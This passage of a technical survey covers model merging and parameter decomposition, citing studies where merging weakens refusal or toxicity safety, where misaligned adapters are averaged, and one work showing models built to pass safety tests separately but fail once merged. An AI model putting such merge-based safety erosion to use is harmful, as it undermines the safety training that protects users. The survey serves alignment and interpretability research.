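In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) merged a maths adapter and a code adapter for Llama-7B. They tested the merge on GSM-Hard, word problems with awkward numbers that the model solves by writing a short program. The base model solved 5.9 per cent, the code adapter 8.0, the maths adapter 14.2 and the merge 21.1. If the gains had added up, the merge would have solved 16.3 per cent, so the interaction was +4.8 points. Adding the gains in log-odds instead predicts 18.7 per cent, and sampling error on 1,319 problems could explain the remaining gap of 2.4 points.

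Prabhakar and colleagues also argue that at least 5 per cent of the problems must be ones that neither adapter could solve alone. Their argument assumes that fine-tuning never made the model fail a problem it could already solve. Without that assumption, the two adapters could between them have solved up to 22.2 per cent, more than the merge did.

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes a merge of a Japanese language model and two English maths models. On maths problems that required an answer in Japanese, the three models scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent, and the merge scored 52.0. The merge did much better than any parent, but its gain over the shared base model was slightly less than the sum of the parents' gains. The base model scored 2.0, so adding the three gains would give 54.0.

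These merges did well partly because someone tuned them. Prabhakar and colleagues trained a coefficient for each adapter in every layer, while Akiba and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on 1,069 translated problems. An untuned TIES merge of the same three models scored 4.4 per cent. Zhou and Rodolà tried a range of merging weights for the oracles, but they chose the separate merging weights for each part of the network to reproduce the joint oracle's weights, not to find as many secret words as possible. Tuning directly for secret words might do better, but it might also fail. A model needs both Japanese and maths to answer a maths problem in Japanese, whereas neither oracle's training task is obviously part of finding a secret word.

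### How much follows from averaging?

These results are unsurprising only if behaviour changes in proportion to the weights. In that case, averaging models keeps the behaviour they share, weakens behaviour that only one of them has and adds nothing new.

| Merge | Prediction if rates were linear in the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two misaligned adapters, equal weights | 100% of their average broad misalignment | 92–95% |
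| Misaligned and benign adapters, equal weights | 50% of the broad misalignment | About 1% |
| Qwen medical adapter with a 40% share of a benign one | 60% of each harm | 10% of broad, 37% of narrow |
| Average of two oracles | At most 9.5% of secret words | Up to 12.6% |

Linearity predicts the first row roughly correctly but is badly wrong about how quickly misalignment disappears. Zhou and Rodolà point out that it also can't explain why two harms carried by the same adapter fade at different speeds. Averaging cannot reproduce the joint oracle's weights, because no weighted sum of the parents equals them, but the merge could still have the joint oracle's ability.

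### Refusal against recognition

Merging can also make one trained safety behaviour displace another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. They trained one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, using about 9,000 examples, and the other to refuse jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), using about 262,000. They then merged the two models, weighting them equally.

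| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Refusal survived every merge, but grading accuracy fell below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not simply cancel. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in size, since the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in each layer.

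To test this, they retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples and merged again. The plain average still graded only 10.5 per cent of prompts correctly, and its refusal rate fell to 58.8 per cent. DARE-TIES changed much more, grading 20.0 per cent correctly and refusing only 29.2 per cent of jailbreaks. Training-set size therefore seems to affect which behaviour dominates, but equalising the sets did not produce a model that could do both. The new refusal model was also weaker on its own, refusing 77.0 per cent of jailbreaks, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size.

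The very low grading scores probably reflect a conflict between refusing and grading more than a loss of knowledge. A model that refuses a prompt instead of grading it can score badly even if it recognises the harm. This conflict would explain why the grading model refused almost no jailbreaks and why even the base model scored far below chance. Weight disentanglement could not help much here, because a harmful prompt is a natural input for both tasks. Testing whether the merged model's internal states still distinguish levels of harm would show whether it had stopped recognising harm or only stopped reporting it.

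### Mixing an aligned model with its base

The simplest merge that can weaken safety training combines a model with an earlier version of itself. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) interpolated between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained to follow instructions and behave safely. They wanted to make the tuned models less overconfident without losing accuracy, and often succeeded. They also measured safety on ToxiGen, a test of toxicity, and WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge.

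| Model | Share of instruction-tuned weights | ToxiGen safety (higher is safer) | WMDP accuracy (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 |
| | 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| | 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| | 0% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| | 90% | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| | 50% | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| | 0% (base) | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Moving Gemma's weights a tenth of the way back to the base model lowered its toxicity safety score by 28 points. Its instruction-following score fell only from 77.1 to 76.2 per cent, so an engineer who checked only ordinary benchmarks would have had little reason to worry. Hazardous knowledge hardly changed, which makes sense because the base and tuned models had about the same amount to begin with.

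The size of the drop in safety may partly reflect the test. Gemma's ToxiGen score stayed between 43.2 and 43.3 from the base model to the equal merge. This looks more like a floor on the score, perhaps because the model gave the same answer to every item, than a steady level of toxicity.

Hu and colleagues argue that a merge of this kind is always at least as safe as the public base model. Their own figures slightly contradict this, since every Qwen merge scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, and most scored slightly worse than both parents on WMDP. The argument depends on intermediate weights producing intermediate behaviour, which averaging does not guarantee. In the worst case, someone can deliberately build models that each pass safety tests but whose merge fails them, as *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates.

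Merging with an aligned model can also restore safety. In *BYOL* (2026), models specialised in Chichewa and Māori scored worse than the standard instruction-tuned Gemma-3 on English tests of toxicity and social bias. After merging, their scores closely matched Gemma-3's, even though the language specialist had a weight of 0.6 in the Chichewa merge. The English tests don't show whether the merged models are equally safe in Chichewa or Māori, the languages people would use them for.

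## How does parameter decomposition write a network as a sum of parts?

Task arithmetic and merging add together weight changes from fine-tuning. Parameter decomposition instead starts with one trained network and searches for vectors in weight space that sum to the network's weights, such that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. If such vectors exist, researchers could study a large network a few small parts at a time, and perhaps remove an ability by removing the parts that produce it.

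One neuron often contributes to several unrelated computations, and one computation often uses many neurons, so individual neurons and layers are poor choices for the parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. A single vector in weight space could hold that fact. Shrinking the weights' component along this vector would change the output on inputs that require the fact, but should have no effect on other inputs, even if the component is shrunk to zero.

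### Splitting weights instead of activations

Most earlier methods decompose a network's activations. For example, researchers train a transcoder to replace one of a transformer's feed-forward layers by computing the layer's outputs from its inputs. The transcoder has many more units than the layer, and only a few are active at once. The active units often have a recognisable meaning. But a transcoder is a different function from the layer, so it may compute similar outputs in a different way. Larger transcoders also tend to split a broad unit into several narrower ones, which makes it unclear how many units the layer "really" needs.

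Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of parts. Any combination of these parts is a valid setting of the weights, and the nonlinear functions between the layers don't change.

A small network shows what the parts can look like. It compresses five numbers into two and expands them back to five, with output ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 by 5 matrix. Usually only one input is active. Suppose the columns of W have length 1 and point in directions 72 degrees apart, and every entry of b is −0.31. If the first input is 1 and the rest are 0, then WᵀWx is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Adding b and applying the ReLU gives (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). Deleting the other four columns of W gives the same output. The natural parts are therefore the five columns, each written as a 2 by 5 matrix with zeros in the other columns. Singular value decomposition cannot find them, because it splits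 a 2 by 5 matrix into at most two pieces.

The nonlinearity helps in this network because, without the ReLU, the unused columns would leave stray signals in the output, and removing those columns would change it.

### Two earlier methods

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Each part is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network. One loss penalises the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the parts. For each input, APD uses the gradient of the output to estimate how much each part matters and keeps the k parts with the highest scores. A second loss trains the sum of those k parts to reproduce the network's output. A third loss penalises parts that span many layers or have high rank.

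APD recovered the five columns in the small network, though each part was about 11 per cent too short. It was impractical for much larger networks, because splitting a network of 28 million weights into 10,000 such parts would take 280 billion numbers. The user also has to guess k in advance, and gradients poorly predict the effect of removing a whole part, for the same reason that the linear approximation failed for CLIP's task vectors.

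*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which save memory as LoRA's thin matrices do. SPD replaces the gradient scores and the fixed k with small networks that learn to predict which subcomponents each input needs. During training, it shrinks the others by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. On the five-column network, the parts had the right direction and were within about 1 per cent of the right length.

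APD and SPD gave different results on another toy network, which computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons. APD split the network's output matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly all in use whichever function the network was computing, so they amounted to a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD's result is correct and that k was badly chosen for APD, because SPD's parts match the network's computations more closely. Comparing the sums could not settle the question, because both methods train their parts to sum to the same matrix.

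*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) extended SPD to small transformers, including a single layer of GPT-2 small. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published the first decomposition of a whole language model, using adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

### Making the sum exact

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ + Δ.

In each rank-one subcomponent UVᵀ, V is the direction it responds to and U is the direction it writes to. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, as in the five-column example. The last term, Δ, is the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents, and it can have any rank.

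VPD defines Δ as W minus the sum of the other terms, so the full sum is exact before training begins. It would be exact even if every subcomponent were filled with random numbers. A loss on the size of Δ trains the subcomponents to account for nearly all of W, but W can still be divided among them in many ways.

### Which parts does each token need?

A second network, the causal importance function, takes the original network's activations as input and gives every subcomponent a score g between 0 and 1 at each token position. A score of 1 means the output depends on the subcomponent at that position, and a score of 0 means that removing all or part of it should make no difference. Δ always has a score of 0. In the main experiment, this second network is a transformer with about 540 million weights, based on the layer sizes that Bushnaq and colleagues list. That is about 19 times as many as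 VPD decomposed.

VPD tests the scores by multiplying each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can end up at any strength, and one with g = 0.3 at anything from 30 to 100 per cent. The masked network should produce the same output as the original for every choice of r.

The simpler test of switching off all the unimportant subcomponents at once is too easy to pass. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a sham decomposition with a separate part for every training text, each a set of weights built to give the right output on that text, plus one extra part that makes them all sum exactly to the network's weights. On any training text, switching off everything except that text's part reproduces the output perfectly, even though the parts are only a lookup table and have nothing to do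 with how the network works. Leaving some of the other parts partly on would expose the sham, because they would interfere with the part for that text.

If the network passes for every r, then on that input the unimportant parts have no effect, alone or in any combination, so they don't interact. This is similar to weight disentanglement, with subcomponents in place of task vectors and token positions in place of tasks. The test doesn't restrict how the important parts interact with one another.

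No one can test every r, so VPD uses some random ones, as in SPD, and others adjusted by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible. Random masks can miss serious failures. Suppose 1,000 unimportant subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.01, half up and half down. Random masks typically change the total by about 0.09, but keeping all the upward shifts and removing all the downward ones changes it by 5.

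Some of these worst cases are unfair, since a network whose circuits share neurons always has a little noise from the circuits it isn't using. VPD therefore carries its adversarial masks over from one batch of text to the next during training, so that the optimiser cannot tune them to the noise in a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without adversarial training, some masks of supposedly unimportant parts made the output worse than random. Even with adversarial training, the finished decomposition holds up only when the search for harmful masks is limited.

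### The five losses

VPD trains the subcomponents and the causal importance function together on a weighted sum of five losses. In the table, D(r) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and masked outputs. This divergence is another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A batch has n token positions, VPD decomposes N weights, and s_c is the sum of gᵖ for subcomponent c over all n positions.

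| Loss | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | D(r) for random r | 0.5 |
| Adversarial masks | maximum of D(r) over r | 0.5 |
| Importance | (1/n) Σ s_c | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | (1/n) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c) | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | (1/N) Σ Δᵢⱼ² | 10,000,000 |

The importance loss stops the method from scoring everything as 1, which would satisfy both mask losses without explaining anything. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A score of 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01 at p = 2 but about 0.4 at p = 0.4, so by the end of training the loss strongly pushes small scores down to zero.

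The frequency loss favours parts that each do a single job. Two unrelated mechanisms that write to the same direction can add up to one rank-one matrix, and the importance loss doesn't penalise combining them. Suppose the combined part is important at 1,000 positions, and each mechanism alone would be important at 500. Ignoring the factor 1/n, the importance loss is 1,000 either way, while the frequency loss is about 9,970 for the combined part and 8,970 in total for the two separate parts. Even with the frequency loss, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along V or against it.

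### The decomposed language model

The model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text collection. VPD decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 28 million weights, but not its embeddings. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 ended up in use. An average token position needed 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent.

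Those 205 subcomponents hold between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from. All 9,972 together hold between 15 and 38 million, about as many as the weights they describe. The decomposition therefore uses far fewer numbers than the original weights for any one token, but not for the whole model.

Many of the subcomponents have roles that are easy to describe. One in the second attention layer is important on "and", "or" and "but", while a pair in the same layer directs attention to recent tokens and is important at nearly every position. Bushnaq and colleagues say that VPD would have difficulty separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. The method can separate two mechanisms only if the model uses one without the other on some inputs.

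How much of the model's ability the subcomponents capture depends on which ones stay on:

| Subcomponents kept, without Δ | Loss per token | Share of training compute needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the parts that VPD marks as important lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about a fifth. The resulting loss equals the original model's loss after only 12 per cent of its training. Most of what the model learned after that is either missing from the short description or depends on parts that VPD marks as unimportant.

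### Different parts with the same sum

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with several random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another run. The average cosine similarity of the best matches was 0.48 for the U vectors and 0.52 for the V vectors, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents, which match only if both vectors do, the average was 0.28. The subcomponents from every run sum exactly to the same weights, so the exact sum is no evidence that a run has found the network's real parts or that the parts it found are independent.

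Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because a mechanism of rank two or more can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in many equally good ways. Grouping the subcomponents into larger parameter components should remove this ambiguity, but it raised the similarity only to 0.32. The grouping method was not carefully tuned, so a better one might raise it further. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, statements like "this is the part that does X" would be relative to a particular run.

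The number of parts is more stable than the parts themselves. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). By contrast, the number of units that transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the transcoders' size.

They also report that only 2.7 per cent of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57 per cent for units in small and large transcoders. This low rate is weaker evidence against splitting, because VPD's subcomponents rarely match well between runs anyway.

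### How does VPD compare with transcoders?

For their main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward layers with sparse versions and measured how much the model's loss rose. They compared VPD with transcoders that each replace one layer and with cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several layers. VPD raised the loss less than either kind at every level of sparsity, whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per layer or active parameters.

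But VPD trains its parts to reproduce the model's final output, which is also what the test measures, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers retrained the transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's lead disappeared.

The retrained transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. In one setup, each transcoder received the original model's activations. In another, it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The third replaced one layer at a time. The table gives the increase in loss for transcoders that each replace one layer, and for VPD with every subcomponent above g = 0 switched on.

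| Method and training setup | Tested in the same setup | Tested in a different setup |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5, with earlier errors |
| Transcoders, earlier errors included | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2, with original activations |
| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99, with all four replaced |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 in all three setups | – |

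The transcoders trained with earlier errors evidently learned to correct for them, so they were no longer copies of the layers they replaced. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's somewhat higher loss to its faithfulness to the original model. That is plausible, though VPD also has an advantage in this test because its random masks already expose it to networks where only some matrices are altered.

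They also compared how easy the parts are to interpret. A language model saw several texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on each layer's activations, but only when the researchers ignored importance scores below 0.1.

These results favour VPD when the parts need to behave consistently as the rest of the network changes, as editing requires. A transcoder trained for one fixed setup achieves lower loss in that setup.

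### Decomposing only part of what a network does

Bushnaq and colleagues consider parameter decomposition more or less ready for use on models people care about, but those models are thousands of times larger than this one. Decomposing only the weights that matter for certain inputs takes less compute. Christensen and Riggs did this by running SPD on single prompts. However, a few prompts use only some directions in the network's activations, so the parts are arbitrary in all the other directions. Removing such a part can have unpredictable effects on other text.

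*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) solved this problem by training on the chosen inputs and ordinary text together. On the chosen inputs, a few subcomponents must reproduce the network's output even when an optimiser can remove any amount of Δ. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on. Δ therefore absorbs every mechanism that the network doesn't use on the chosen inputs, and the sum is still exact even if the subcomponents cover only a small part of the network.

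On the same four-layer model, they chose CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, and found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7 per cent of the compute of the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but its divergence was at least 2 on every other kind of text they tried.

They also applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, using just two lines of Python as the chosen inputs, and found 248 subcomponents.

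Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that networks sometimes perform one task through several redundant mechanisms. The subcomponents might then capture one mechanism and leave another in Δ, so an engineer who deleted the subcomponents to remove an ability could leave a working copy behind.

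## Do the parts of a decomposed network act independently?

Deleting a part from a decomposed network is a useful edit only if the other parts keep working as before. This isn't guaranteed even when the parts add up exactly to the network's weights, so parameter decomposition relies on a stronger assumption called weight linearity. Under this assumption, each mechanism has its own vector of weights, which is enough to run the mechanism alone, and these vectors add up to the network's weights. Researchers who work on these methods disagree about whether real networks satisfy this assumption.

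### A matrix that resists splitting

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as the directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866), which are 120 degrees apart. One of its matrices is 5 times the identity, so it makes every feature five times larger. The obvious split gives each feature a rank-one part, 5vvᵀ, which reads the feature and writes it back at five times the size. On v₁, the first part alone gives 5v₁, as it should. But the sum of the three parts, writing each matrix row by row, is

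[5, 0; 0, 0] + [1.25, −2.17; −2.17, 3.75] + [1.25, 2.17; 2.17, 3.75] = [7.5, 0; 0, 7.5],

which is 7.5 times the identity.

The excess comes from overlap between the features. The parts for v₂ and v₃ also respond to v₁, and together they write −2.5v₂ − 2.5v₃, which equals 2.5v₁. Shrinking every part by a third makes the sum exact, but then the first part alone gives only 3.3v₁, so no single scaling makes both the sum and the individual part correct. With n directions spread evenly through d dimensions, the sum is too large by a factor of n/d, so the excess grows as features are added.

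It makes more sense to treat the whole matrix as one part of rank two, because it does the same thing to every input and has no separate mechanism for each feature. SPD's result on a toy network containing a 2 by 2 identity matrix fits this view. It found two subcomponents that were always in use together and summed to the identity. The example therefore rules out giving every feature its own part, but it doesn't refute weight linearity.

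Weight linearity clearly holds in some toy networks, including the one with five columns, but each weight in those networks belongs to just one part, so the networks are easy to split. Neurons in language models usually take part in many computations, so it is much less obvious that their weights can be divided the same way.

### Shared neurons

The main argument against weight linearity is that a neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, it outputs 0.3. Removing the weight on x₂ lowers the output to zero, because x₁ now has to exceed 1 instead of 0.5 to activate the neuron. With hundreds of inputs to each neuron, the weights would have to be arranged in a rather special way for some parts to be removable without disrupting the others.

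Theoretical work on "circuits in superposition" describes how a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons if each circuit spreads over many neurons and only a few circuits are active at once. In these constructions, the circuits' weights sum to the network's weights, and the inactive circuits add only a little noise. But no trained network is yet known to work this way. The toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons probably doesn't, although it once looked like an example.

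Bushnaq and colleagues argue that training should push the parts of a network to act independently. If one feed-forward layer both looks up the Eiffel Tower's city and does arithmetic on months, interactions between the two circuits would cause wrong answers.

They also made a rough check on their four-layer language model. For each pair of subcomponents in the first matrix of a feed-forward layer, they multiplied how strongly the pair wrote to the same neurons by how often both were important and strongly active on the same token. Most pairs scored far lower than a subcomponent paired with itself. Many of the high scores came from related subcomponents or from a few subcomponents that overlapped with nearly everything, and the second layer had an unusually large number of them. The score measures only the opportunity to interact, so two subcomponents that share neurons could still have little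 joint effect on the output.

### Removing parts without adding them

Mechanistic faithfulness does not by itself require weight linearity. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. Keeping any selection of them takes seven sets of weights: one for each mechanism alone, one for each pair, and one for all three. On an input that needs only A, mechanistic faithfulness requires the four sets that include A to give the same output. Weight linearity adds that all seven are sums of the same three vectors, so that

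θ_AB = θ_A + θ_B and θ_ABC = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C.

A shared threshold can satisfy the first condition and break the second. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x_A + x_B − 1), and x_A and x_B are never on together. To run A alone, the neuron needs a weight of 1 on x_A and the same threshold term of −1. When x_A is 3, this version and the full neuron both output 2. The same is true for B. But adding the parameters of the two versions counts the threshold twice, giving ReLU(x_A + x_B − 2), which outputs 1 for the same input.

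The parts sum correctly if the threshold is made a third part, used by both mechanisms. Then neither A's weight nor B's is enough by itself, and an explanation of A has to include the threshold it shares with B. VPD builds every masked network by adding parts, so its training losses test faithfulness and additivity together.

### Why every combination has to work

Bushnaq and colleagues require unimportant parts to be removable in any combination, which excludes the sham lookup table. This stricter rule also counts parts that cancel each other as important. For example, if one part raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 2.

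The rule also allows researchers to combine explanations. Suppose the parts in a set S₁ reproduce the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ reproduce it on x₂. A single account of both inputs needs a network made from both sets to work on each of them:

f(x₁; S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁; S₁) and f(x₂; S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂; S₂).

This follows if the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination. Any part in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁, so it can be on or off. The three-way split of the 2 by 2 matrix fails this condition. On v₁, the first part alone gives (5, 0), but the first two parts together give (6.25, −2.17). Someone who studied each feature separately and found each explanation perfect would be wrong about the two together.

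### How well does VPD's decomposition pass?

To test the finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the mix of unimportant parts whose removal does the most damage. They measured the damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's output over 128 texts of 512 tokens.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
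| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A divergence of 0.83 means that the tokens the original model expects typically become about 2.3 times less likely. A divergence of 40.2 is far worse than that of a model that gives all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, which would be at most 10.8. So removing only "unimportant" parts can ruin the model's output.

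Average cases are much better. With random masks, the loss corresponds to 27 per cent of the original model's training compute. Keeping only the important parts gives 12 per cent, or 8 per cent if a part needs an importance score above 0.5 to stay on. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active units out of many. When one with 16 million units replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the loss corresponded to 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. VPD's figures are respectable beside that, but the comparison is loose because the two models differ so much in size and training.

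In response to the adversarial results, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full robustness may be the wrong requirement, because an adversary can exploit noise from circuits that the network isn't using. They suggest requiring instead that the decomposition hold up under the removals people would actually make, on the inputs they care about. For example, an engineer who removes parts used for biology is very unlikely to accidentally pick a combination tuned to the noise in some unrelated text.

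This seems a sensible standard for editing, but it explains less of the table than one might hope. The optimiser had to use the same masks for all 128 texts, which limits how much it can exploit noise, so damage on this scale probably reflects some systematic faults in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is possible, and they are unsure whether the current level is enough for combining explanations. It is also hard to say how many search steps a realistic edit is equivalent to. Removing every part involved in biology, for example, is neither a random choice nor a worst case, and the most direct way to learn its effect is to test it.

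### When a few parts seem to be enough

The difference between these tests matters when researchers explain a single prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still make the four-layer model predict "her" after "The princess lost" with everything else switched off, and found six. Some carry the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the others respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only those six active, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the original model.

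The rest of the network also matters. When an adversary chose which of the other parts stayed on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce "her" but cannot suppress pathways that favour other words. A second search, using adversarial masks, found a set of 150 subcomponents. This set was still incomplete, because an adversary could lower the probability to 0.443.

In a second case study, the prompt is an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", and the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output parts at the last position reduces this to 0.015. In a set of 158 subcomponents chosen for this prediction, removing the same parts leaves the probability at about 1.000 if everything outside the set is off. With adversarial masks, it drops to 0.021, close to the real model's result. An auditor who relied on the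 easier test, in which everything outside the set is off, would wrongly conclude that the second layer's attention plays no role.

### Do two bracket parts add up?

The bracket example also includes the four measurements needed to check additivity for a pair of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the two subcomponents with the largest direct influence on the closing bracket, one in the last layer's feed-forward block and one in the third layer's, separately and then together. They report only the probabilities. The log-odds, predictions and comparison below come from a separate calculation using their rounded figures.

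| Scale | Original | Last-layer part removed | Third-layer part removed | Both removed | Additive prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.547 | 0.158 | 0.243 | 0.046 | −0.146 |
| Log-odds | 0.19 | −1.67 | −1.14 | −3.03 | −3.00 |

Removing each part separately lowers the probability by 0.389 and 0.304. These drops sum to 0.693, which is more than the original probability of 0.547, so adding them predicts a negative probability. In log-odds, the separate effects are −1.86 and −1.32. Their unrounded values sum to −3.19, and the observed joint effect is −3.22. Converted back to a probability, the additive prediction for removing both parts is 0.048, and the measured value is 0.046.

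On the log-odds scale, the interaction is only about 1 per cent of the joint effect, so the separate effects of the two parts nearly add up to their joint effect. This is striking, especially because both parts are important here and VPD doesn't stop important parts from interacting. However, the result covers only one pair of parts on one prompt. The log-odds also compare the closing bracket with all other tokens combined, so the result doesn't show that the effects on those tokens' individual logits add up. When both parts were missing, the model shifted its probability to other delimiters, such as round brackets.

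The wiring gives some reason to suspect that the parts' apparent independence was luck. The third-layer part writes to the output directly, but it also feeds subcomponents in the last layer, including one that drives the last-layer part. Removing the third-layer part should therefore change how much the last-layer part contributes. Several such effects may have roughly cancelled out.

### How removing one part changes another

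Even if two parts have separate weights, one may process the other's output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses a simple case, an attention head and the feed-forward layer that follows it in the same block. Removing part of the head's output also changes the feed-forward layer's output, because that layer takes the head's output as input. An estimate that only subtracts the removed contribution misses this second change. This error does not arise when only the feed-forward layer is edited, because the head's output is computed first.

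*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) extends the analysis to edits in different layers. For two layers, the remainder after accounting for each edit alone is the same four-model difference used for task vectors, and can again be written as a double integral of a mixed second derivative. To get a useful limit on the interaction from this integral, one must bound how strongly each attention layer between the edits can amplify a change. Khemais derives a bound on a single attention head's response to a change in one token. The bound held at all 12 sites tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but chaining such bounds over many layers would probably make them too loose to be informative.

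In the same model, Khemais located the heads and feed-forward layers that work out which of two named people a sentence should end with. Removing them produced a measurable interaction in three of the five instances tested. These are whole architectural units, and VPD subcomponents might interact less. Still, the result makes it risky to assume from one good match that the effects of removals are usually additive.

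### Rewriting one part by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried editing the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after the opening colon or equals sign. These characters have many other uses, so applying the change to every colon would do a lot of damage. The decomposition contained six subcomponents in the third layer that responded to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere.

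They picked one of these and left its reading direction V alone. They replaced its writing direction U with a multiple of the direction that raises the logit of "o". In terms of the weights, the edit is

W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ,

where û is the direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. The sign is negative because this subcomponent's activation happens to be negative on emoticons. The edit is a rank-one weight change, so it is the same kind of object as a rank-one LoRA adapter, except that nobody trained it.

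For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples. Each example was an emoticon with the 20 tokens on either side, and the training penalised changes to the surrounding predictions. They then compared how much each method disturbed other tokens for a given probability of "o":

| Adapter trained on | Side effects on the 40 surrounding tokens | Side effects on other text |
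|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Adapter better | Hand edit better |
| 947 examples | Adapter better | Adapter better |

With plenty of examples, ordinary training was better on both counts. The hand edit still did better than the small adapter on other text, which suggests that the reading direction picks out emoticons and that ten examples were too few for an adapter to learn where not to act. The comparison may also favor the adapters, since the researchers used the decomposition to find the adapters' training examples.

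In other ways the test favoured the hand edit. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, and most behaviours will not be so neatly separated. Some of the side effects may arise in the last layer, which reads the new signal before it reaches the output. The researchers suggest combining the two methods by training an adapter whose reading direction is fixed to that of a known subcomponent. This would keep the edit's target interpretable and let training find a less disruptive writing direction.

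### Do better edits need an exact sum?

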